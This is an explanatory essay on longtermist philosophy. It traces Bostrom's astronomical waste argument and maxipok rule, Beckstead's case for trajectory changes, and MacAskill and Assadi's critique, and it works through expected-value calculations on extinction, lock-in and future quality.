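# Beckstead's trajectory changes and Bostrom's maxipok rule: what astronomical stakes tell us to prioritise

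## Bostrom's argument and the maxipok rule

Maxipok is the rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe either wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroys most of what that life could have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the rule at Oxford University in the early 2000s. Its main support is the astronomical waste argument, that reducing existential risk should be a priority because the future could be enormous. Supporters of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority, often cite this argument. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that the same premises support the broader aim of improving the world's long-run trajectory,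 and that preventing existential catastrophe is only one way to do so.

Bostrom's reasoning relies on expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 lives for certain.

### What a delay costs

Stars are burning whether or not anyone uses their energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) treated the unused energy as a loss and tried to quantify it. The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and holds roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom gave two estimates of how many people an advanced civilisation could support there.

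One estimate allows for people who exist as computer simulations. Bostrom drew on published engineering proposals to estimate that the energy and material around one star could support 10⁴² computing operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could run about 10²⁵ minds. The more cautious estimate assumes that people remain biological and that an average star could sustain ten billion of them. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses as many potential lives as could be sustained at one time.

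| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per year of delay | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Bostrom rounds the per-second figure for simulated people to 10²⁹, which is about three times too high, and gives "over" 10¹³ for biological people. An error of that size doesn't affect the argument. Bostrom also declined to use a much larger published estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

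If these lives would be worth living, as Bostrom assumes, the obvious conclusion is to hurry. Settling space one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives even on the cautious estimate, and no ordinary charity could do as much good.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concluded the opposite, because civilisation might never settle the stars. An existential catastrophe would waste all or nearly all of the future, much more than a delay would.

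A little algebra shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate *v* per year, that it will remain usable for *T* years, and that civilisation has a probability *p* of ever getting there. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *v* × *T*. A delay of *d* years takes *d* years off the front, since the stars burn out on the same date whenever anyone arrives. Now let the delay buy extra safety, so that the probability of success rises by Δ. The expected value becomes (*p* + Δ) × *v* × (*T* − *d*), and the bargain breaks even when

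*d* = Δ × *T* / (*p* + Δ).

If the future lasts one billion years, the break-even delay for raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. The break-even delay for raising it from 50 to 51 percent is nearly twenty million years. Ten million years is therefore the shortest break-even delay for a gain of one percentage point in a billion-year future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is correct.

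The rate *v* does not appear in the result, so the choice between safety and speed is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The gains from both are fractions of the same total. The population figures do matter when comparing existential risk reduction with everything else a philanthropist might do. On the biological estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain about 10³⁰ lives, so cutting existential risk by one part in a billion would be worth 10²¹ lives in expectation.

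The result does depend on *T*. If the supercluster were usable for only 10,000 years, one percentage point of safety would justify about a century of delay. That is still more delay than most policies could cause, but far less than ten million years.

*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts the same point in relative terms. The universe has lasted about ten billion years, so its usable resources probably do not decay by much more than one part in ten billion each year. A decade of delay then loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over that decade reduces expected value by a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry also notes that later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause, although Bostrom coined the phrase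 for the loss from delay.

Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". This does not count against technology, since a civilisation that never developed the means to leave Earth would also have lost most of its potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counted permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster in its own right. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before the weapons they would have to counter.

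### What the argument assumes

*Astronomical Waste* is addressed to what *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later article from the research organisation Forethought, calls "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians". Totalists want the greatest sum of well-being, and they count the creation of a new happy life as a gain. Someone who is risk-neutral ranks actions by expected value alone, and so has no preference for a certain benefit over a larger but unlikely one with the same expected value. Risk neutrality matters a great deal when the alternative is, say, a malaria programme that will certainly save lives, but much less in the choice between safety and speed, where both options have uncertain effects on the same distant future.

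The argument also assumes that future lives count as much as present ones. If value instead lost one percent of its weight each year, an endless future would be worth only about a hundred years of value at the starting rate. A one-percentage-point gain in safety would then be worth a delay of one year rather than ten million. Bostrom wrote that the argument could accommodate "some degree of time-discounting", but this is true only if the discount rate is very low or falls over time. Most utilitarians reject discounting well-being for its date alone, so the assumption is not controversial among the argument's intended audience.

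Other assumptions are easier to relax. The argument does not require hedonism, since people who value friendship, character or beauty reach the same result as long as more of these goods is better. Only a significant part of what is valuable has to add up in this way. Bostrom set aside the difficulty that arises if our actions affect infinitely many people.

Views that count only people who exist now or will exist anyway give a different answer. On these views, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years each for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom accepted that this makes existential risk a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. The stakes become astronomical again if people now alive have some chance of surviving long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. Faster technological progress then regains much of its importance, because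 people who die of old age while others make technology safe will miss those benefits.

### From extinction to maxipok

The algebra above treats the future as something civilisation either gets or loses. Extinction is the plainest way to lose it, but Bostrom's concept was wider from the start. The 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the paper sorts such outcomes into four kinds:

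- **Bangs:** sudden extinction, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** humanity survives but can never develop further.
- **Shrieks:** an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses what we value.

Unlike ordinary disasters, these are permanent. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

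In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the definition of existential risk, which now refers to the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". *Astronomical Waste* had described the goal as maximising the probability that colonisation will eventually occur. Because the 2013 definition specifies "desirable" development, a civilisation could fill the supercluster and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if what it built there was nearly worthless.

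The 2013 paper also restates maxipok, and many readers know the rule from there. Bostrom had already named the rule in the last section of *Existential Risks*, whose first version dates from 2001, before *Astronomical Waste* and its arithmetic. His case for it in 2002 was that an existential disaster would be enormously bad and was not improbable. He thought it misguided to put the probability below 25 percent, but added that even one percent would deserve very serious attention.

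Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk always remains, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does. Maximin would then favour whatever would be most pleasant if extinction were near, such as partying. Maxipok avoids this because it ranks actions by the probability of disaster. Bostrom called it "a kind of satisficing rule", one that aims at a good enough result. It counts all outcomes that avoid catastrophe the same, and Beckstead's objection starts from that feature.

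### Why use a rule of thumb at all

In 2002, Bostrom described maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are moral aims other than preventing global disaster, and he never offered it as a moral law. He intended it only for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, to keep them from spending effort on projects that feel good but achieve little.

Still, someone who believes in maximising expected value might ask why they should not do so directly. Bostrom (2014) answered with a comparison to chess in a talk in Oxford, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but the number of positions grows far too fast. Chess programs instead look perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then score the position with a simple formula that counts pieces, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. None of these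 is the same as winning, but they are easy to measure, and we know from experience that they correlate with winning.

A moral agent trying to affect the next billion years is in a worse position than the chess player. "Maximise expected value" is the correct goal for a utilitarian, but it gives almost no help in choosing between two actual projects, because the difficulty is working out which has the higher expected value. It is clear how to pursue a target such as "get more people into this room", but not whether it is worth pursuing. Bostrom proposed maxipok as a compromise, meant to be clear enough to guide action and closely enough tied to value that achieving it is very probably good.

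The compromise depends on facts about the world. In the talk, Bostrom pictured the human condition as an unstable middle region. Given enough time, civilisation either goes extinct or reaches technological maturity and spreads through space, with little left to stop it. If that picture is right, which of these happens matters far more than most other things. The rule also doesn't settle which policies reduce existential risk. Bostrom was confident that international peace and cooperation reduce it, but could not say whether economic growth raises or lowers it.

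### Has Bostrom changed position?

In the same talk, Bostrom named two cases in which maxipok gives the wrong answer. One is a future with so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. Accepting slightly more existential risk could be right if it made that future less likely. The other is a trajectory change that is "less than drastic". Beckstead had spoken at the same event that morning, a year after publishing the objection and receiving a reply from Bostrom. Bostrom conceded these exceptions but did not estimate how often they arise, and he kept using the rule for the rest of the talk.

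More recent work appears to point more strongly the other way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when humanity should launch an artificial intelligence far beyond human ability, given that the launch might kill everyone. His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. If waiting makes the launch safer, a short delay can be worthwhile. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50 percent.

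The gap between eight months and ten million years comes from whose lives count. The 2026 paper adopts the view that only existing people matter, and its results are in line with what Bostrom outlined for that view in 2003. The paper leaves for later work an analysis that includes all possible future people, but a footnote repeats without objection the 2003 finding that, when those people count, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

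Readers on the forum LessWrong pressed the point in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper's author lists *Existential Risks*, *Astronomical Waste* and the 2013 paper as earlier work, and so is evidently Bostrom. He replied that "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", but said it might be one component of a more plausible view. He defended the earlier papers on similar grounds, as attempts to work out what follows from an impersonal perspective, one that gives weight to everyone who might ever live. Bostrom has not withdrawn the argument, but this description of it is more modest than the phrase "priority number one, two, three and four", although the 2003 paper addressed that instruction to utilitarians.

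## Beckstead's case for trajectory changes, and whether smaller changes can last

Bostrom's arithmetic compares making the future safer with making it arrive earlier. A third option is to make the future slightly better for as long as it lasts, without changing when it arrives or how likely it is. Beckstead (2013) argued in a Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that such improvements may deserve as much thought as existential risk. Beckstead made the same case that year in a LessWrong post, where readers doubted that small improvements would last.

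### Three kinds of benefit

Curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life and the parents more free time. Beckstead called such fairly short-run and predictable gains **proximate benefits**. The child may also become a more productive worker, so that the country's economy grows very slightly faster and some inventions arrive a little sooner. This is **speeding up development**, which moves the world along the same path more quickly. Both differ from a **trajectory change**, which alters the path itself.

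Beckstead pictured a trajectory as a collection of graphs, each plotting something important over time, such as wealth, technology, happiness or how well things are going overall. Preventing an existential catastrophe would change these curves enormously. Losing a much-loved species of dolphin would change them far less, but it would still be a trajectory change.

The idea resembles path dependence, a concept from the social sciences. An arrangement is path-dependent if it could easily have been different but is now hard to change because of past events. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout happened to be convenient for making typewriters, many people learned to type on it, and having everyone use the same layout has advantages.

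The US Constitution is a more important example. A particular group of men wrote it and could easily have written something different, but it is now difficult to amend, so it is partly self-sustaining. Beckstead contrasted cases like this with the light bulb. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have later, so Edison mostly sped up development. The rise of Christianity changed the trajectory, because nothing guaranteed that a dominant world religion would teach Christian morality.

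Some keyboard layouts and constitutions have lasted for a century or two, but Beckstead was interested in effects that last for millions or billions of years, the period that contains most of the future's value.

### The step that does not follow

Beckstead accepted much of Bostrom's reasoning. In his dissertation, he gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion, so its expected future is at least 10 billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, which is 100 times better than making the present century go twice as well. Faster progress could realistically gain at most a few decades. Leaving indirect effects aside, reducing existential risk is therefore better than both proximate benefits and faster development.

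The same multiplication applies to anything that improves the whole future by some fraction. If slightly better moral teaching made the future one millionth better, the gain would also be worth 10,000 years. Beckstead pointed out that changes in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse. None of these changes would be the "drastic" loss in Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, so they have no weight under maxipok.

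In the LessWrong post, Beckstead laid out Bostrom's argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomical.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomical too.
3. If the future is that valuable, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
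5. If humanity's potential matters most and some actions reduce existential risk in this way, then the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

Step 5 is the weak one. Even if we accept from the earlier steps that a great deal is at stake and that we can do something about existential risk, it does not follow that reducing this risk is the best way to improve the long-term future. Those steps do not compare it with other ways. The size of a problem is only weak evidence that we should work on it first, even though preventing extinction would obviously do more good than making the future one millionth better. We also need to know how much effort others are already putting in, how much progress is possible and what additional resources would achieve.

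Beckstead proposed replacing the end of the argument:

- **4′.** Some of our actions change the world's trajectory, in expectation, by more than a ridiculously small amount.
- **5′.** If humanity's potential matters most and some actions change the trajectory in this way, then the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory.
- **6′.** Therefore the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory.

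Preventing an existential catastrophe is a trajectory change, so anyone who accepts step 4 should accept 4′. The new conclusion is more plausible than Bostrom's because it claims less, but it is also less useful as advice, since "improve the trajectory" is not much easier to apply than "maximise expected value". Bostrom similarly warned in an e-mailed reply that a philosopher can keep weakening a principle until it is almost certainly true but quite sterile.

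The new conclusion does not rule out ordinary good works either, because speeding up development can itself change the trajectory. Beckstead illustrated this with a deliberately speculative calculation. Suppose the next century carries a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers, such a war has a 1 percent chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and a major nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. If faster development got the world through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. Extinction risk would then fall by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years. Beckstead accepted that someone using other figures might find that faster development raises the risk, but he thought the effects were unlikely to cancel out.

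Beckstead's claim about priorities was therefore quite modest. In the dissertation, Beckstead describes existential risk reduction as potentially the most attractive way of shaping the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like. In the post, Beckstead argues that the astronomical waste argument doesn't settle whether reducing existential risk should take priority over smaller trajectory changes, which do less good when they succeed but may be much easier to achieve.

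### A worked comparison

Suppose civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives has a value of 100. One programme would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, and another would make every future in which civilisation survives 1 percent better.

| | Chance of survival | Value if civilisation survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80% | 100 | 80 |
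| Remove one point of extinction risk | 81% | 100 | 81 |
| Make surviving futures 1% better | 80% | 101 | 80.8 |

Removing the risk adds 1 and improving the future adds 0.8. The improvement is worth a little less because there is a one-in-five chance that nobody will be there to benefit. If it costs less than four-fifths as much as removing the risk, it is the better buy. Which programme is cheaper depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people have already taken the easy opportunities, neither of which we can infer from the size of the future.

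The choice of units can make the comparison look more lopsided than it is. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) also assumed an 80 percent chance of survival, but he measured surviving futures against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve and suggested that they might average only 10 percent of that. Raising survival by one percentage point would then add 0.1 percent of the best feasible value, while raising quality from 10 to 11 percent would add 0.8 percent, or eight times as much. But raising quality from 10 to 11 percent means making the future a tenth better, which is much harder than making it 1 percent better. MacAskill thinks that work on quality is more neglected than work on survival but probably less tractable, which he regards as the strongest argument against prioritising it.

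Some policies reduce the risk of extinction but make civilisation worse. In Forethought's article on maxipok, MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If there are no other risks, and a surviving civilisation without the world government is worth 100, then expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, we should still choose the world government, because a 5 percent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

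The phrase "at all future times" matters a great deal here. Suppose the future would last a billion years, but people threw off the authoritarian controls after a thousand. The loss would then be 5 percent of a thousand years' value, or 50 years' worth, while the extra safety would be worth ten million years, so maxipok would be right about the world government.

### Could later generations repair everything except extinction?

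Alyssa Vance raised this problem in a comment on Beckstead's post in May 2013. Vance argued that our descendants will know far more than we do and can change anything they dislike about their society, whereas nobody can undo extinction. Any change we make now to the English language, the American political system or the New York subway would almost certainly be irrelevant in five thousand years, just as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt are irrelevant to us. Vance allowed one exception, a tyrannical constitution enforced for ever by unbeatable technology, but noted that Bostrom would already count this as an existential catastrophe.

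Vance asked for an example of a change that met four conditions. Later people could never reverse it, even when reversing it would be a good idea. The loss would be significant even compared with extinction. It would not itself be extinction or anything close to it. And we could influence it at least as predictably as we can prevent existential catastrophes.

Requiring the loss to be significant compared with extinction is too strict. A small permanent loss can deserve attention if preventing it takes few enough resources, and a loss nearly as bad as extinction would count as an existential catastrophe anyway. The difficulty of predicting lasting effects is a more serious problem. An effect that is as likely to be bad as good adds nothing to expected value, however long it lasts.

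Beckstead first replied that values may well be path-dependent, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that standards such as base-ten arithmetic might conceivably last for trillions of years. One respondent called the suggestion preposterous and asked what influence the theologian Peter Abelard has had on modern values that anyone in the twelfth century could have predicted. Beckstead answered that the effects need not be predictable one by one. If Pontius Pilate had Jesus crucified, that decision helped to shape two thousand years of religion and politics, though nobody could have foreseen how. Beckstead held that some states of affairs today might still make good outcomes more likely overall. That is possible, but Pilate's case is poor evidence for it, because it shows only that one decision had lasting effects, not that anyone could have steered them.

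In a later comment Beckstead apologised for having been defensive. Later people probably will notice and repair most flaws in their civilisation, Beckstead conceded, as long as they have the right values and are roughly on the right track. He then offered three tentative examples of flaws that they might not repair:

- **Resource shares.** An early market divides up resources according to wealth. People who would use them well start with less, so less ever goes to good uses.
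- **Hard-to-amend law.** A constitution unfairly favours some groups, and reform needs a large majority that never forms.
- **Entrenched standards.** Everyone adopts a slightly inferior technology early on, and switching would cost more than it is worth.

Beckstead thought that each entrenched standard could reduce the future's value by only an extremely small fraction, though there might be many such standards. He had no quantitative arguments for any of this and saw no clear way to develop them.

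The most plausible exception to Vance's rule is a change in values, which Beckstead had already discussed in the dissertation. People repair what they recognise as a problem, so if a civilisation comes to approve of something we would consider a serious flaw, greater knowledge and power may not lead it to fix that flaw. But values have changed a great deal over the last thousand years, so a shift that begins today may not survive the next thousand.

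### What could make a change permanent

None of Beckstead's examples included a mechanism that could hold an arrangement in place for millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi propose two in Forethought's article, both of which could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task as well as a person.

Human constitutions change partly because the people who enforce them die and their successors want something else. An AGI need not die, because it could copy itself exactly and keep backups in many places. It could also reload earlier versions to check whether its goals had drifted. A dominant power with such a system could enforce one form of government indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude in *AGI and lock in* that an AGI-based institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps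 trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They mostly discuss what is feasible, and only briefly whether people would want such an institution.

Unequal shares of resources could become permanent once space is divided up. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that an advanced civilisation could defend a star system even against a much richer attacker. The distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit across light-years, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the groups that first settle each system could keep it and preserve their values and form of government there. A slightly larger share for groups with better values would then make the future slightly better for as long as anyone lives there.

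Lock-in would also greatly shorten the time a change has to survive without help. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who seizes power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and reaches AGI before those twenty years run out.

As a rough calculation, suppose a reform makes society 1 percent better and has a 1 percent chance of being reversed each year. It will last about 100 years on average, so in a billion-year future it adds only one billionth of the total value. Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a lock-in 30 years from now will make existing arrangements permanent. The reform has a 74 percent chance of surviving until then, so its expected contribution is 0.1 × 0.74 × 1 percent, or about 0.07 percent of the total, which is over 700,000 times as much. Even a small chance of lock-in can therefore account for nearly all of a reform's long-term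 value.

However, "permanent" here has to mean a billion years. If the lock-in lasted only a million years, the reform would contribute less than one part in a million. That is still far more than it would contribute without any lock-in, but the gap between millions and trillions of years in *AGI and lock in* matters.

### Does everything else wash out?

An AGI may not be able to keep its values fixed for so long. It would presumably keep learning, and new evidence could change how it pursues its goals. New evidence might even change what the goals mean, as one commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's argument suggested in 2026. Backups would help detect altered code, but they would not settle how to apply an old constitution to situations its designers never imagined. The same commenter added that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which over a very long time could give a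 society chances to escape lock-in. An annual chance of escape of one in a million would be enough to end most lock-ins within a few million years.

MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They support this judgement by describing how lock-in could happen, without deriving a probability. The mechanisms they describe make very long-lasting changes credible, but their estimate of how likely lock-in is remains hard to assess.

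The value of preventing extinction also depends on how long the benefit lasts. If civilisation faced a 1 percent risk of extinction every year for ever, surviving a particular threat today would add only about another century on average. Beckstead argued that a long future is possible only if humanity can reach a state in which the risk of destruction in any given century is extremely small. Smaller trajectory changes can last through a long future only if humanity reaches that state and later people leave the changes in place. The second condition puts them at a disadvantage, whose size depends mostly on the chance of lock-in.

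Even if the sceptics are right that nothing except the end of civilisation has permanent effects, Forethought's article explains why this would not vindicate maxipok. Maxipok also guards against permanent tyranny and stagnation, which could not happen if everything short of extinction had only temporary effects. A sceptic about persistence should instead maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, a rule MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS.

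The two rules would lead to different work. If AI killed all humans and then built its own civilisation, a civilisation of human origin would still exist. Max-PS would give no reason to prevent this, so its supporters would not work on making AI systems pursue the goals we intend. That work, called AI alignment, is the highest priority in Toby Ord's account of existential risk. Supporters of Max-PS would still have reason to prevent a pandemic that left no successor of any kind.

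Defenders of maxipok who appeal to persistence must therefore hold that terrible arrangements can last for ever but mediocre ones cannot. Vance's exception for an unbreakable tyranny comes close to this view. But technology that could enforce a tyrannical constitution for a billion years could presumably also enforce one that is only 5 percent worse than the alternative. Defenders of maxipok need a reason to think that a civilisation with the slightly worse constitution would improve anyway, for instance because any reasonably good society eventually reaches something close to the best possible future.

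## Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom had suggested this reason in 2013, in the e-mail that Beckstead published with the LessWrong post. He thought that many civilisations that are good enough might gradually approach the best possible path. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since being stuck for ever in a "radically suboptimal" state is one. If he was right on both points, what matters is whether we get a very good future or a very bad one, because few possible futures fall in between.

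Bostrom accepted that if plausible futures range smoothly from bad to good, existential risk is a less useful concept and we need "a more complicated calculation". He conceded that futures may partly follow this pattern, since global values and the ability to coordinate could vary by degrees, and in some scenarios the long-run outcome would vary with them. He tentatively suggested aiming for a civilisation that we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and otherwise to find good compromises.

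Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question. But he argued that we would need to be highly confident of it before the astronomical waste argument alone could justify prioritising existential risk reduction over other trajectory changes.

### Thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, defended maxipok in the comments under Beckstead's post. He found the post too abstract, and thought the rule rests on the particular risks we face, which have thresholds, as well as on the size of the future. One of his examples came from the philosopher Derek Parfit: killing the last thousand people on Earth would be much worse than killing everyone else and leaving those thousand alive. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to have a threshold too, which he called "a pass-fail test": either someone builds a stable, self-improving AI with suitable goals, or something happens first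 that makes this permanently impossible.

Beckstead replied that such thresholds were important possibilities, but that a decentralised world of markets and democracies was also possible, and that gradual changes might matter a great deal in such a world.

Even a real threshold need not make the outcome all or nothing, because two AI systems could both pass Yudkowsky's test and still produce futures of different quality. But Yudkowsky had in mind systems that would work out what people ought to want, without relying on a fixed list of values, so small errors at the start might correct themselves. This would be the convergence Bostrom describes, carried out by an AI.

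### How large a loss is "drastic"?

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss of potential but doesn't specify what percentage counts as drastic. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's article, describes a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A looser reading might also count losing a third of the future's value.

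Maxipok can lead to the wrong priority under either reading of "drastic". Suppose we can remove only one of two dangers: a 1 percent chance of extinction, or a 2 percent chance of a lock-in that reduces the future's value by 30 percent. The expected losses are 1 percent and 0.6 percent, so we should prevent extinction. But if a 30 percent loss counts as drastic, following maxipok means preventing the lock-in, because it is the more probable catastrophe. If the chance of the lock-in is instead 10 percent, its expected loss is 3 percent, so we should prevent it. But if a 30 percent loss is not drastic, following maxipok means ignoring the lock-in.

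Maxipok treats every loss above its threshold as total and any smaller loss as zero. This is accurate only if few likely outcomes fall between total loss and no loss. Otherwise, moving the threshold only changes which losses are counted wrongly.

### Separating survival from quality

MacAskill and Assadi make the dispute more precise with a formula. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which we simply waste the time or money we could have spent. *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case, and *Kx* and *Kb* are the expected values of the future if we do avoid it. The action then adds

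(*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*).

The part before the plus sign is the action's **existential impact**, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's **trajectory impact**, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The formula comes from subtracting the baseline's expected value, *Pb* × *Kb*, from the action's, *Px* × *Kx*, then adding and subtracting *Px* × *Kb*.

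In the world government case, the status quo is the baseline and *Kb* is 1. The extra safety has an existential impact of +0.01 and the authoritarian control has a trajectory impact of −0.05, so the net effect is −0.04. The world government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5 percent.

The formula sets the value of every existential catastrophe at zero. This is reasonable for extinction, but it gives a permanent dictatorship that is merely bleak the same value as one that tortures its subjects. If *C* stands for the average value of a catastrophe, a fuller version would replace *Kb* in the existential impact with *Kb* − *Cb* and add (1 − *Px*) × (*Cx* − *Cb*) to count the value of making catastrophes less bad. Bostrom's concern about futures worse than nothing would fall under that extra term.

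Maxipok works if the trajectory impact is always negligible. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders rely on an assumption they call Dichotomy: the value that human-originating life adds to the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Possible futures cluster either near zero or at some high value, with few in between, and nothing we do can move a future out of these clusters. They add two assumptions that they consider fairly innocuous: we can change the probability of landing in the lower cluster, and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters.

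Whether the differences between good futures are small enough to ignore depends on how much we can change the odds of extinction. On a graph that shows extinction at zero, futures worth 95 and 100 would look like one cluster, yet in the world-government case the difference between them outweighs the whole benefit of preventing extinction. For someone who can lower extinction risk by only one in a million, a difference of one part in 100,000 between good futures would matter more, if they could reliably bring it about. Two clusters therefore justify maxipok only if the upper one is extremely narrow.

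### Do good civilisations converge?

On the convergence view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of what is possible might go on to achieve 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. A dictator who expected moral arguments to be persuasive could arrange never to hear them. But Bostrom claimed only that "many sufficiently good" civilisations would converge, and he could count such a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Societies that are fairly decent but mistaken are harder cases for the convergence view.

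There is an economic argument that wealth would help such societies. Selfish spending brings diminishing returns, since a tenth house adds less than the first, but someone who wants to do good can keep doing it with each extra unit of money. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Beyond 1,000 units, spending another unit on themselves adds less than the 0.001 they would get from spending it on doing good. Someone with 2,000 units therefore gives away half, and someone with a billion gives away 99.9999 percent, even though their moral motivation is very weak.

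MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires do not level off. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. Many people might each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People acting on moral motives can also spend on the wrong things, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they pool their evidence. The commenter accepted that sharing facts won't bring agreement between people with fixed causes, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Agreement is also doubtful for everyone else, because the theorems behind the suggestion assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, and moral philosophers have shared their arguments for centuries without agreeing.

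*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, argues that even a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could miss most of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill score a future at 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between extinction and the best future we could feasibly reach. A single mistake might lose most of the value. People might own vast numbers of digital minds that deserve better, fill space with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. The inhabitants might not notice, just as the injustice of slavery often wasn't obvious to people at the time.

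To show how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average score is about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 percent of others scores only about 0.48.

This result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If one underlying cause, such as how carefully people reason about ethics, set them all to the same level, the average score would rise to about 0.17, and the chance of scoring above 0.5 would rise from less than one in a thousand to about 13 percent. But neither version of the model supports Dichotomy. Scores cluster near zero and become steadily less common towards 1, with no second cluster, and a small improvement in any factor makes the future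 slightly better.

A narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common because people set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. A low score also doesn't imply misery. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a future worth only 0.00001 of the best could still be vastly better than the world today.

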